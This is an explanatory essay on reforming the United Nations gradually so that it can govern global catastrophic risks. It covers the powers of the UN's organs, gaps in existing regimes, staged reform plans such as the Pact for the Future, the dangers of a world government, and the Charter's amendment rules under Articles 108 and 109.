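# Gradual reform of the United Nations to govern global catastrophic risks

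## What the United Nations can and cannot do about global catastrophes

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states whose first purpose is to maintain international peace and security. Delegates signed its founding treaty, the Charter, on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear explosion, and they wrote it with wars between states in mind. Governments and researchers now also worry about other disasters that could strike people everywhere at once, including engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI. No part of the UN has a general mandate over such disasters. Some reformers want to create one by changing the organisation gradually over decades. Whether that plan is sensible depends a good deal on what the UN's existing parts can do.

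A *global catastrophic risk* is, loosely, a risk of serious harm to people on a worldwide scale. *Existential risk* is the extreme kind, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers disagree about how much harm is enough to count as a global catastrophe. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the UN's disaster-risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today), or a change in humanity's course from which it could still recover. They concede that the figure is arbitrary and report that other researchers prefer 25 per cent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, set a far lower threshold of tens of millions of people harmed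 or trillions of dollars lost.

COVID-19 passes Fisher and Sandberg's test but was about a hundred times too small to reach the 10 per cent threshold. It killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, which Stauffer and colleagues give as around 0.1 per cent of the world's population. The choice of threshold matters for institutions because governments have some practice with events of COVID's size and none with anything a hundred times larger. Stauffer and colleagues argue that present systems suit events of known frequency and manageable severity but do not suit worst cases.

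Some of these disasters would kill mainly through their later effects. A nuclear war would kill most people within a few kilometres of each explosion over a city, but even more could die afterwards if smoke blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. A large asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption could also block sunlight and cool the planet. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts on a UN list of 302 hazards to find out which can escalate like this, and identified ten. They classed climate change and AI separately, as processes that create or amplify other hazards.

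### Who can decide what

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. Important questions, including the budget and recommendations on peace and security, require a two-thirds majority. Most of its resolutions are recommendations that states may ignore, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks. However, the Assembly also approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members, who must then pay their shares. A state that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it. The Assembly is also the easiest place in the UN system to start new work, because it can create subsidiary bodies without a new treaty or the Council's consent.

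The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it unless it is procedural. All UN members have agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can order sanctions, up to cutting off a country's trade and communications. If it judges sanctions inadequate, it can authorise military action with forces that member states supply.

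The United Nations Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Security Council could in principle apply the phrase to an engineered pathogen or an AI system. This matters because laboratories and data centres sit inside states, and Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Council takes enforcement measures. The veto limits this power, because a permanent member can block enforcement against itself. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, the oldest man-made catastrophic risk, and they are the states with the recognised right to hold them. The Council is the only UN organ with compulsory powers, and it cannot use those powers against these five states.

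The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and has no vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council. Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that may threaten international peace and security, but the Council decides how to respond.

Other bodies do much of the practical work. Specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) have their own treaties, members and budgets, and are linked to the UN by agreements. The Assembly and the 54-member Economic and Social Council can examine what the agencies do and make recommendations, but cannot give them orders. Other treaties have their own regular conferences of member states, secretariats and, occasionally, inspectors. Each treaty binds only the states that join it, and those states decide how strong to make it.

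Two weapons treaties show how much that last point matters. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) compares them as they stood in 2019. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff, a budget of around €70 million a year and a system of inspections. The ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no inspections, after negotiators failed to agree on any in the early 2000s. Nobody thinks biological weapons are less dangerous by enough to justify this gap.

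### Six functions, and who performs them

Governing a catastrophic risk takes several kinds of work. Somebody has to assess the danger, and governments that distrust each other have to believe the assessment. States have to make rules about the activity that creates the danger. Somebody has to verify that states and companies follow the rules, through inspection, monitoring or records, since few governments will give up a weapon or a lucrative technology on a rival's word. Breaking the rules has to have consequences. If prevention fails, somebody has to respond with vaccines, food or other aid. Somebody also has to pay for all this, in quiet years as well as after a scare.

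The table covers these functions for each of six risks. Most entries come from Rhodes and Kemp and describe the world in 2019. "None" means Rhodes and Kemp name no dedicated international body.

| Risk | Assessing | Making rules | Verifying | Enforcing | Responding | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Expert networks around the atomic-energy and test-ban bodies | Non-Proliferation Treaty; 2017 prohibition treaty; bilateral arms agreements | International Atomic Energy Agency; test-ban monitoring network | Security Council, subject to veto | None; general disaster relief, too small for the task | Member states, for the agencies; none for recovery |
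| Pandemics | WHO and the animal-health and food agencies | WHO's International Health Regulations | None; many states lack the required capacities | None | WHO and its outbreak network; weak national systems | World Bank facility; most states had not funded their own gaps |
| Biological weapons | Science academies and institutes, informally | 1925 Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention; Resolution 1540 | None for the convention; Secretary-General can investigate alleged use | Security Council, subject to veto | Same outbreak systems as for pandemics | Member states, for a unit of three staff |
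| Climate change | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 1992 climate convention; Kyoto Protocol; Paris Agreement | National reports; no inspectors | Weak compliance procedures | None for tipping points or sudden catastrophe | Green Climate Fund; Global Environment Facility |
| Asteroid impact | International Asteroid Warning Network | UN outer-space committee, by recommendation | Little to verify; observers share data | None | Space agencies plan deflection; little preparation for an impact | National space agencies, NASA above all |
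| Advanced AI | Expert groups and companies | Competing sets of voluntary principles | None | None | None | None |

The Security Council is the only body in the enforcement column with real power, and it appears only where the risk is a weapon. Assessment is in far better shape, partly because scientists can organise much of it themselves. The arrangements for asteroids work tolerably well with almost no law, and they don't need inspectors because no state gains by hiding an asteroid. Inspection matters more for AI developers and weapons laboratories, which may have a great deal to hide.

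The UN's role has changed in two areas since 2019. WHO's members have adopted a pandemic agreement, and the General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI. Neither step provides for inspections or penalties.

### What the survey found

Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, first issued their survey in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation. They treated the arrangements for each risk as a "regime complex", a set of institutions that deal with the same international issue. They mapped eight hazards, three of which are not in the table, namely super-volcanic eruptions, unknown risks and solar geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). The survey also groups pandemics with biological and chemical weapons, while the table lists pandemics and biological weapons separately. They added two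 "drivers" that make societies more vulnerable, inequality and ecological collapse, chosen because they had contributed to the fall of earlier civilisations. For each hazard and driver, they recorded what existing arrangements cover, where the gaps are and which issues need attention. They counted scientists' networks, campaigners and companies as well as states, because some fields have little else. The monitoring of dangerous volcanoes, for example, depends mostly on associations of volcanologists and national observatories.

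Rhodes and Kemp found plenty of law on nuclear war, climate change, and the combined field of pandemics and biological and chemical weapons, but they doubted how well much of it works. States had been negotiating under the climate convention since 1992, yet the emissions paths of the late 2010s still pointed to between 2.0 and 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. In other areas, they found more gaps than rules. They described the development of AI with roughly human-level abilities as ungoverned, and cited a 2017 count of 45 projects working towards it, of which only 15 did safety research. Global environmental treaties can work, though. Rhodes and Kemp judged that the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the treaties on the ozone layer, govern ozone depletion effectively.

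Rhodes and Kemp's most useful finding for a reformer may be that the response to a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a large volcanic eruption would fall to the world's general disaster arrangements. At the UN, these centre on the Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Sendai Framework, a non-binding plan for 2015 to 2030. Both concentrate on natural hazards well below catastrophic scale, so several regimes depend on arrangements that nobody designed for catastrophes. The three hazards also share a threat to food supplies, because each could cool the planet. One plan for feeding people through a few years of failed harvests would therefore serve for all of them. Rhodes and Kemp call general preparedness an obvious priority for that sort of reason, while admitting that they could not rank the gaps in individual regimes against one another.

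Rhodes and Kemp also found no central body with the power to foresee these risks or coordinate responses to them. They are cautious about creating more institutions because intergovernmental bodies are already short of money, poorer states struggle to take part in so many forums, and greater complexity makes cooperation harder and rules more likely to conflict. Their five recommendations therefore mostly aim to make better use of what already exists. They recommend looking for instruments that address several risks together, studying how the drivers and hazards interact, examining where work on one risk helps or harms work on another, and strengthening the UN's capacity for foresight and oversight. The fifth recommendation is a "tail risk treaty", an agreement whose duties tighten quickly once early signs of a catastrophic change appear.

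This survey of institutions is stronger evidence about which risks they cover than about how well they perform. States might improvise in a crisis where no body exists, and an existing body may do almost nothing. Rhodes and Kemp say they could not assess how far intelligence agencies share warnings. The absence of inspectors or of a binding rule is easier to establish, and the survey is hard to dispute on those points.

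### What "gradual" means

Reformers who want to fill such gaps by amending the Charter need, among other things, ratification by all five permanent members. This obstacle has led to interest in slower routes. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by Mahoney and Thelen, gives the standard account of these, building on earlier work by Kathleen Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck. It uses the example of Britain's House of Lords, which survived but became a rather different institution through successive reforms. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish this chamber of aristocrats. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative government added life peers in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members around 2000.

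They distinguish four types of gradual change. Their own cases come from national politics, but the UN offers an example of each.

- *Layering* adds new rules on top of old ones or beside them: in 2015 states added the Paris Agreement to the climate convention of 1992 and left the convention in place.
- *Conversion* puts existing rules to a new use: in 2004 the Security Council used its power over threats to the peace to require all states, through Resolution 1540, to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups.
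- *Drift* happens when the rules stay the same while the world changes around them: the five permanent seats date from 1945, when the UN had 51 members.
- *Displacement* removes old rules and brings in new ones: the Sendai Framework took the place of the Hyogo Framework, the UN's disaster plan for the previous decade.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the type of change to expect depends on how easily defenders of the status quo can block it and how much discretion the rules leave to those who apply them. When defenders have strong vetoes, rules that leave little discretion tend to produce layering, and rules that leave a lot tend to produce drift. When vetoes are weak, rules that leave little discretion are open to displacement, and rules that leave a lot are open to conversion. A strong veto obstructs conversion as well as outright replacement, because its holder can usually block a new use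 of an old rule.

This suggests that the Security Council will change through layering and drift. Resolution 1540 was nevertheless a conversion, which was possible because no permanent member objected. Mahoney and Thelen note that an actor with a strong veto over one institution may have none over another, and no state has a formal veto in the General Assembly or in many of the agencies. Reformers therefore have more room to make changes outside the Council, although the bodies there have less power.

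Layering is the type of UN reform most likely to get past the vetoes, but it is also the most likely to worsen the fragmentation that Rhodes and Kemp described, unless reformers give the new bodies some power to coordinate the old ones. Each new panel, fund or treaty creates another forum that a small foreign ministry has to staff, and its mandate may clash with existing ones.

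## Plans that spread reform over decades

Several groups of reformers have tried to plan around the veto by starting with changes that states can make without amending the Charter. They leave changes that need the permanent members' consent for later, hoping that those members will by then find it harder to refuse. The plans differ most in their final goals. One leads to a world legislature, while others are meant only to keep the UN useful until its centenary in 2045.

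### From advice to world law

In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (2019), Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff set out the most far-reaching of these plans. They propose reforms in popular representation, finance, courts, disarmament and the UN's executive, and in each area they separate what states could do now from what would need a revised Charter.

Lopez-Claros and his co-authors propose several reforms that could start now. The General Assembly could create a world parliamentary assembly to advise it, and appoint an attorney general to advise UN bodies on whether their plans were lawful. It could also charge every member the same share of national income. A rate of 0.1 per cent would have raised about $80 billion a year on 2017 figures, compared with the $48 billion the whole UN system received in 2015. They also want a permanent technical body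 to assess global catastrophic risks, and an expert commission to begin work on disarmament.

The second stage would turn the UN into something close to a government. The Assembly would pass binding laws by weighted voting, at first only on peace and security and the global environment. An Executive Council of 24 members, with no vetoes, would replace the Security Council. The United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union would each have a seat, and the remaining countries would share the other nineteen. The International Court of Justice, which now needs the consent of the states involved in a case, would have jurisdiction over every member. States would disarm in steps of three to five years, with observers checking each step, until they kept only what they needed to maintain order at home. Meanwhile an International Peace Force would grow until it was stronger than any national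 army. The plan sets no date for having the new Charter and the money in place, but from then the force would need about five years to become operational and ten to reach full strength.

In *Some Immediate Steps Forward* (2020), a chapter of their later book, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff explained that growing trust would allow states to move from one stage to the next. Their model is European integration. Six countries began in 1951 with coal and steel, a narrow field where the benefits of cooperation were obvious, and added new fields as confidence grew. The European Parliament began as an advisory group of national parliamentarians and later became directly elected, and they want the world assembly to develop the same way. They suggest that global cooperation start with climate change. States would agree on a binding limit for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, share out enforceable duties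 to respect it, and extend the method to other risks once it had worked.

The comparison with Europe makes the plan look more feasible than it is. European integration began with six neighbours that wanted to bind themselves, and its members still took until 1987 to give up unanimity for a range of decisions. The UN has 193 members, several of them armed against each other. Climate is also an odd choice for an easy start, since states have so far avoided binding limits and set their own targets under the Paris Agreement.

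Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose that, if a permanent member refused to ratify a new Charter, a majority of states could found a successor organisation, absorb the UN's staff and agencies, and let the other states join when they were ready. They write that tinkering has failed and that the problems are too urgent for gradual change, so their early steps are preparation for one large constitutional change. The timetable has already slipped. They wanted equal-rate dues within five years and a tax on currency trading from 2024, but states have adopted neither.

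### The official programme

The UN has its own staged programme, with much more modest aims. In 2020, on the organisation's 75th anniversary, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations. His September 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, discussed existential risk by name, which was new for a document of this kind. He proposed a Futures Lab to study long-term trends, a report on global risks every five years, a special envoy and a declaration for future generations, a new role for the dormant Trusteeship Council, and an Emergency Platform for large crises. States would consider these proposals at a Summit of the Future.

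Specialists liked the foresight proposals. Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (2023) describes a survey of 189 futurists and related experts in 54 countries, more than half of whom rated the Futures Lab the most important of five proposals. People in these fields could be expected to favour more foresight work, and they had no vote on the proposals.

The summit, planned for 2023, met in September 2024. States adopted the Pact for the Future, a list of 56 actions, with two annexes: a Global Digital Compact on technology and a Declaration on Future Generations. Durch, Larik and Ponzio (2025), in *Just Security and Global Governance*, checked how three reforms they had long advocated fared in the Pact. The first was a forum joining the G20 group of large economies with the UN and the international financial institutions. An international commission had proposed it in 2015,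 and Guterres recommended a version in 2021. The Pact endorsed a summit every two years, with the first expected in September 2025, about ten years after the commission's proposal. The second reform was a stronger Peacebuilding Commission, the UN body that helps countries avoid a return to war. The Pact supported a review of peacebuilding, but Durch, Larik and Ponzio expected little from it. The third was reform of the Security Council. States agreed that Africa is under-represented and that the veto needs limits, but they changed neither the seats nor the veto.

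Much of what Guterres wanted had also been weakened. The declaration survived as an annex. The Emergency Platform was in dispute well before the summit. According to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025), Guterres had still not appointed the envoy in March 2025 but promised to do so later that year. The Pact omitted two ideas from outside the UN, a network of parliamentarians and closer cooperation between the Security Council and the International Criminal Court. It is not legally binding, and Durch and colleagues point out that it contains no roadmap for carrying it out.

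The next fixed date is September 2028, by which time the Stimson Center expects high-level reviews of the Pact and both annexes, according to its *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026). Philemon Yang, then the Assembly's president, hoped that early planning would help states correct their course in time, according to the United Nations' *Informal Interactive Dialogue on the Implementation of the Pact for the Future* (2025). Preparations have been uneven. In February 2026, the United Nations' progress tracker page *Paragraph 32(c)* listed the first step towards the Secretary-General's report on the declaration as "Not started". That step was a request to UN bodies for material by the end of March. At a stocktaking meeting in July 2026, which the research institute IISD covered, participants described the 2028 review and the talks on new development goals as the opportunity to turn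 the 56 actions into measurable results, which suggests that the actions had produced few such results after nearly two years.

The review will not be able to compel anyone to act. Annalena Baerbock, Yang's successor, said in remarks published by the United Nations that nearly 80 per cent of the Pact depends on national action. A government that has done nothing by 2028 will face some embarrassment, but perhaps not much if its neighbours have also done nothing.

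### The centenary and the lessons of earlier reforms

Durch, Larik and Ponzio also set goals for two dates after the review. By 2030, they want states to have made real progress on the Pact and on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's existing development targets, treating them as one programme. By 2045, they want a successor to those goals and a UN that represents today's world more than the world of 1945. Groups of willing states would carry the work from one stage to the next, using the Pact as a common platform, which the Assembly could update at any time because it isn't a treaty. They also advise Guterres's successor, who takes office in 2027, to carry out the Pact instead of launching another round of ideas.

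Durch and colleagues worry that the UN will survive but stop mattering. They compare it to the Holy Roman Empire, which lasted for a thousand years but was irrelevant in its final decades, when stronger states ran Europe. On this view, a reformer's first task is to keep governments using the organisation, even if the larger changes never come. This makes 2045 more a deadline for staying relevant than a design for what the UN should become.

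Together First, a campaign for better global governance, made a similar argument earlier. In 2019 it asked Sam Daws, who had worked for Secretary-General Kofi Annan, why past reforms had achieved so little, and it published his ten lessons as *How to save the world*. Daws thinks the obstacles are conflicting interests, money and institutional resistance rather than a lack of ideas, since most of the major risks already have agreed plans. No central authority exists that could adopt a complete new design, so a "big bang" proposal without a political route is not adopted. He therefore argues that until at least 2030 reformers should build on plans that states have already accepted, and that anyone who proposes something for later should explain which conditions have to change first and what would change them.

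Daws observes that negotiators like wording that states have accepted elsewhere, so agreement in a specialised body can spread. The General Assembly's resolution on drug-resistant infections, for example, built on earlier ones from the health, food and animal-health agencies. He also says that publishing an expert panel's report is only the halfway point, because the panel's members or their allies need to spend at least as long again pushing it through governments and institutions. These are one experienced official's conclusions, and his success stories are campaigns with a single aim, such as the landmines treaty, the International Criminal Court or a change in how the UN elects its Secretary-General. None of them changed the powers of the Assembly or the Security Council.

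| Plan | First stage | Later stages | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Claros and colleagues | From 2019: advisory parliament, equal-rate dues, expert bodies | No date for a new Charter; peace force at full strength about ten years after it | Trust gained in one field, willing states, perhaps a crisis |
| Official programme | 2021 report; 2024 Pact | Review in 2028; new development goals after 2030 | National action and periodic review |
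| Durch and colleagues | 2025 to 2030: carry out the Pact and the development goals | By 2045: successor goals and a more representative UN | Groups of states using the Pact as a shared platform |
| Together First | To 2030 at least: build on agreed plans and defend existing bodies | After 2030: larger changes, if their conditions are met | Agreed wording, coalitions, institutions ready for a crisis |

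### Whether small steps build up

All four plans assume that early steps make later ones easier. Climate policy is the usual example. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues credit its reports with helping to bring about the climate convention of 1992 and then the Paris Agreement of 2015. But warming continued as this body of law grew. Durch and colleagues put average global warming in 2024 at 1.47 °C, close to the 1.5 °C limit that states had hoped to respect. A sequence of reforms can proceed as planned and still be too slow or too weak for the problem.

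European integration shows more clearly how one reform can lead to the next. As trade between member states grew, businesses pressed governments to remove the remaining barriers, so the first stage had created people with money at stake in the second. It is hard to see who would press for the next stage after a report on global risks or an advisory parliament. Both produce information and some public attention, which can help, but they do little to change the interests of a government that can block further reform.

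A plan that announces its final goal also risks opposition to its first step. Lopez-Claros and colleagues reassure governments that the parliamentary assembly would have no direct political power and would be hard to see as a threat, but they expect it to become a powerful catalyst for change and, in time, one chamber of a world legislature. A permanent member that believed this prediction would have good reason to resist creating the assembly. A member might well agree to the assembly if it doubted the prediction, but its agreement would then be very weak evidence that it would ever accept world law.

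### The objection that increments make things worse

Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the UN University's policy research centre, thinks the habit of incremental reform is part of the problem. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’ Our Global Governance System*, Day (2024) argues that people favour the present over the future, judge danger by what they have lived through, and find it hard to care about harms in proportion to their size. Institutions run by such people hurry from one crisis to the next. Each reform fixes the latest problem and adds another layer of bureaucracy and coordination, but leaves the underlying fault in place. He adds that making a system more resilient can preserve its flaws. In his view, the bank rescues of 2008 did this by restoring a financial system that then contributed to inequality.

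Day also criticises the usual remedies for catastrophic risk. A central world body, a scientific panel and an envoy for the future all seem to him like things reformers have tried without success. He would have preferred the Pact to recognise rights of future generations, which might change law and policy over time as human rights did. He also suggests an annual-style "gap report" comparing the risks with the world's preparations, a promise by governments to spend a fixed share of income on the future, and envoys in every government who are protected from electoral politics.

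He explains the problem more convincingly than he solves it. The reports, pledges and envoys he proposes would also add layers, and he admits that many governments have failed to keep a similar promise on foreign aid. His plan for a right to spread through the law over 75 years is also about as gradual as reform can be.

Gradualists can reply that the alternatives are worse. Together First warned in 2019 that international cooperation had been declining since about 2015, so anything built to replace existing institutions would probably attract less support than they have. Day himself doubts that states which could not agree on an Emergency Platform would accept a world government. This is a good argument against tearing institutions down, but it doesn't show that adding more works. On that point, Day has some support from the UN itself. At a meeting in April 2026, member states discussed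 how to link the Pact with UN80, the Secretary-General's current internal reform programme. According to IISD, the concept note described the link as critical to dealing with old problems, including a proliferation of mandates. A gradual programme probably has to close or merge bodies as well as create them. Lopez-Claros and colleagues provide for this, but they give the job to their Executive Council, which would not exist until the stage that needs a new Charter.

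### The danger of succeeding

If the most ambitious plan worked, the world would have a legislature whose laws bound everyone, a court whose jurisdiction nobody could refuse and an armed force that no state could resist. These institutions might prevent a nuclear war. But people might also gain control of them and use them to rule everyone else, and nobody outside would be strong enough to stop them.

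The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI. He thinks such an agency could end arms races and solve other problems that rival states cannot, but he worries that if it went bad, all of civilisation would go bad with it. The economist Bryan Caplan, who is more hostile to the idea, argues that totalitarian governments have been vulnerable partly because freer countries existed alongside them, as rivals and as evidence that life could be better. A world government would have no such neighbours, so a tyrannical one could last for a very long time. Permanent tyranny would itself count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive but lose its prospects. Reformers who want a world authority to reduce existential risk therefore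 have to show that it would not create a new one by making permanent tyranny more likely.

Day has a different objection to central authority, which is that it would make poorer decisions. He cites research in which diverse groups solve problems better than small groups of experts, and argues that wide participation is associated with better management of long-term risks. Some of that research is theoretical, and most of it concerns groups much smaller than the world's population, so it cannot establish how a global legislature would behave. But it is evidence against the belief that emergencies are best left to a few powerful people.

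Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose several safeguards. The new authority would begin with only two fields, and they want the reforms to specify and protect key areas of national autonomy. Important decisions in the Executive Council would need 16 of its 24 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other sixteen. Council members would serve two-year terms, renewable by the countries they represent, and would answer to the Assembly, which voters would eventually elect. Judges would serve a single nine-year term, so they would have no reason to seek favor for reappointment. The attorney general would oversee the system's legality, and an ethics office would comment on proposals and represent future generations. They also want states to build confidence through careful mutual disarmament before the new institutions gain any binding powers.

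These rules are sensible, and a coup by one country or a small group would have to get past several of them. But nearly all of them are checks inside the organisation, and Caplan's argument is about the loss of checks outside it. After disarming, a state would have little real ability to resist or leave, because the peace force would still be armed. Lopez-Claros and his co-authors also recognise that many UN members are not democracies, so it is unclear how freely people in much of the world would choose their representatives. A weaker end state, such as one where the Assembly makes binding rules in a few fields and states keep their own forces, would reduce the danger. But the Assembly would then have to rely on those states to enforce the rules against one another.

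The objection barely applies to the official programme, whose Pact is not binding, or to the plans for 2045, which do not include a world army. Governments can support an advisory assembly or a risk report without wanting a world legislature. But people who defend these early steps as the start of a path to a world legislature cannot dismiss the objection by saying that the steps are weak.

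## Amending the Charter

Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose a world legislature and a Security Council without vetoes, both of which would require states to amend the Charter. States have amended it three times, in 1963, 1965 and 1971, each time changing the size of a council or the number of votes needed for a decision. The veto has not changed since 1945. Anyone who wants the UN to have powers over engineered pathogens or AI that bind even the permanent members eventually has to deal with the amendment rules.

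### Articles 108 and 109

Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, gives the ordinary procedure. Two thirds of the members of the General Assembly must adopt the amendment. Then two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify it, which means formally consenting under their own constitutions. The UN has 193 members, so each step takes 129 states, and 65 can block an amendment by withholding support. Because the fraction is of all members, not only those present and voting, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

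Article 108 sets no deadline for ratifying an amendment. Once enough states have ratified it, the amendment binds every member, including as many as 64 that never agreed to it. Few treaties can change a state's obligations without its consent, which helps explain why the requirements are so strict.

Article 109 provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly's members (129) and any nine members of the Security Council can together call one and set its date and place. Each member state has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes by a two-thirds vote. The changes take effect once 129 member states ratify them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

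The veto cannot stop the conference from meeting, because the Council can approve it with any nine votes and the ten elected members could supply them all. To block it, the five permanent members would need two elected members to join them. In 1945 the five could have blocked a conference together without that help, because the Council had eleven members and a conference needed seven votes, one more than the six elected members had. They lost that power when the Council was later enlarged.

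A permanent member can easily defeat the result of an Article 109 conference by not ratifying the new text, without casting a vote or giving a reason. Changing the Charter through Article 109 is therefore no easier than through Article 108, and it also requires a vote to call the conference. The main attraction of Article 109 is that states could bargain over the whole text at once, so a government that lost something in one chapter might gain something in another.

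### The odds of five ratifications

Suppose each permanent member has a 0.8 probability of ratifying a particular amendment, and the five decide independently. The probability that all five ratify is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so an amendment that each member would probably accept would still fail about two times in three. For the amendment to have an even chance, each member's probability of ratifying it would have to be about 0.87.

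The five would not decide independently. They would have negotiated the text together, and the last one to hold out would face pressure from the other four and from well over a hundred other governments. If they always moved together, the chance of all five ratifying would rise to 0.8. Rivalry could instead lower it below 0.33, since China or Russia might distrust an amendment simply because the United States liked it. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five would refuse every time. Each would still ratify with probability 0.8, but the chance of all five doing so would be zero. The figure of 0.33 is therefore an illustration of how quickly separate consents reduce the odds, not a forecast. Relations among the five matter at least as much as the merits of the amendment.

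### The amendments that succeeded

States have completed three rounds of amendment, which changed four articles.

| Article | Change | Assembly adopted it | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 27 | Security Council enlarged from 11 to 15 members; votes needed raised from 7 to 9 | 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | 20 months |
| 61 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 to 27 members | 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | 20 months |
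| 109 | Security Council votes needed to call a review conference raised from 7 to 9 | 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 | 30 months |
| 61 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 to 54 members | 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 | 21 months |

The slowest of these amendments was little more than a correction. In 1963 states enlarged the Security Council but left the number of Council votes required by Article 109 at seven. They had to amend that article separately, which took two and a half years. Even an uncontroversial amendment takes time, because more than a hundred states must ratify it.

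The enlargement of the Security Council is the most encouraging precedent for reformers because all five permanent members had ratified it by the end of August 1965, though only one had voted for it. The Assembly adopted it by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. China, whose seat the government in Taipei then held, voted in favour, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained.

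The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* adopts an explanation from Mahmoud Sharei's doctoral thesis, which argues that the delay between adoption and ratification moved the decision from diplomats in New York to governments, legislatures and citizens at home, who in effect overruled the original vote. Sharei finds the same pattern in both enlargements of the Economic and Social Council. His explanation is plausible for the United States, where the Senate must approve treaties, but it is hard to believe that Soviet citizens or their legislature overruled the Soviet government.

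A simpler explanation is that the permanent members gave up very little in the enlargement, since each kept its veto. The UN's membership had more than doubled since 1945, and many of the new members were former colonies whose goodwill both sides in the Cold War wanted. The precedent shows that a permanent member may ratify an amendment after voting against it in New York, but it gives little reason to expect one to ratify a limit on its own power. It therefore supports current proposals to add seats only if they leave the veto alone.

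Amendments that look trivial can also fail. Articles 53, 77 and 107 still refer to "enemy states", the countries that fought the Charter's signatories in the Second World War. Chakraborty, in *What is ‘enemy state’ in UN Charter, which Japan wants removed*, recounts that the Assembly recognised these clauses as obsolete in 1995 and resolved in 2005 to delete them, but they remain. On 22 September 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked the Assembly to remove them. The Hindustan Times' *Japan’s Leader Calls on U.N. to Drop ‘Enemy State’ Label* explains that China had already claimed that the clauses permit military action against Japan without UN authorisation, and Russia had used them to reject Japan's claim to the southern Kuril Islands. The next day, *Takaichi’s open provocation further proves that the ‘enemy state clauses’ must not* (2026), an opinion piece in China's state-run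 Global Times, insisted that the clauses still have practical value and must stay.

This should worry reformers who plan to leave amendments until later. The deletion seemed routine in 2005, but by 2026 two of the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which must ratify it, had found a use for the obsolete text.

### Why the conference of 1955 never met

Article 109 began as a concession to states that disliked the veto. Finkelstein writes in *Reviewing the United Nations Charter* that many governments at the 1945 San Francisco conference feared the five great powers would work together to dominate the organisation. In *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026), the political scientist Justin Haner quotes the American delegate John Foster Dulles, who acknowledged that governments had accepted the Charter only because it let them review it later.

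The Charter's drafters provided an opportunity to review it in the third paragraph of Article 109. If no review conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. Calling the conference would then require the votes of any seven members of the Security Council and a simple majority of the Assembly, instead of the usual two thirds.

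Both bodies acted under this easier rule, but neither fixed a date. On 21 November 1955 the Assembly resolved to hold a conference at an appropriate time and under "auspicious international circumstances", and set up a committee to consider the time, place and procedures. The Security Council concurred on 16 December by nine votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and France abstaining. The Soviet vote would have blocked an ordinary decision but had no effect here, so practice as well as the Charter's wording supports the claim that the veto does not apply to calling a conference.

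*Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Bellion-Jourdan, 2026) describes how the committee reported several times before its last meeting in September 1967, and each time the Assembly agreed that the moment had not come. Nobody had defined "auspicious", so a government that opposed a review conference could always say that circumstances were still bad, which was usually true during the Cold War. Unable to get a conference, states used Article 108 to enlarge the two councils. This gave the newer members some of what they wanted and probably reduced the pressure for a broader review.

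Bellion-Jourdan, a former diplomat who now advises negotiators, concludes that governments focused too much on the veto and the Cold War and too little on how to organise the talks. Better preparation might have helped, but the committee had twelve years to prepare, and the veto was the main thing the discontented states wanted to review.

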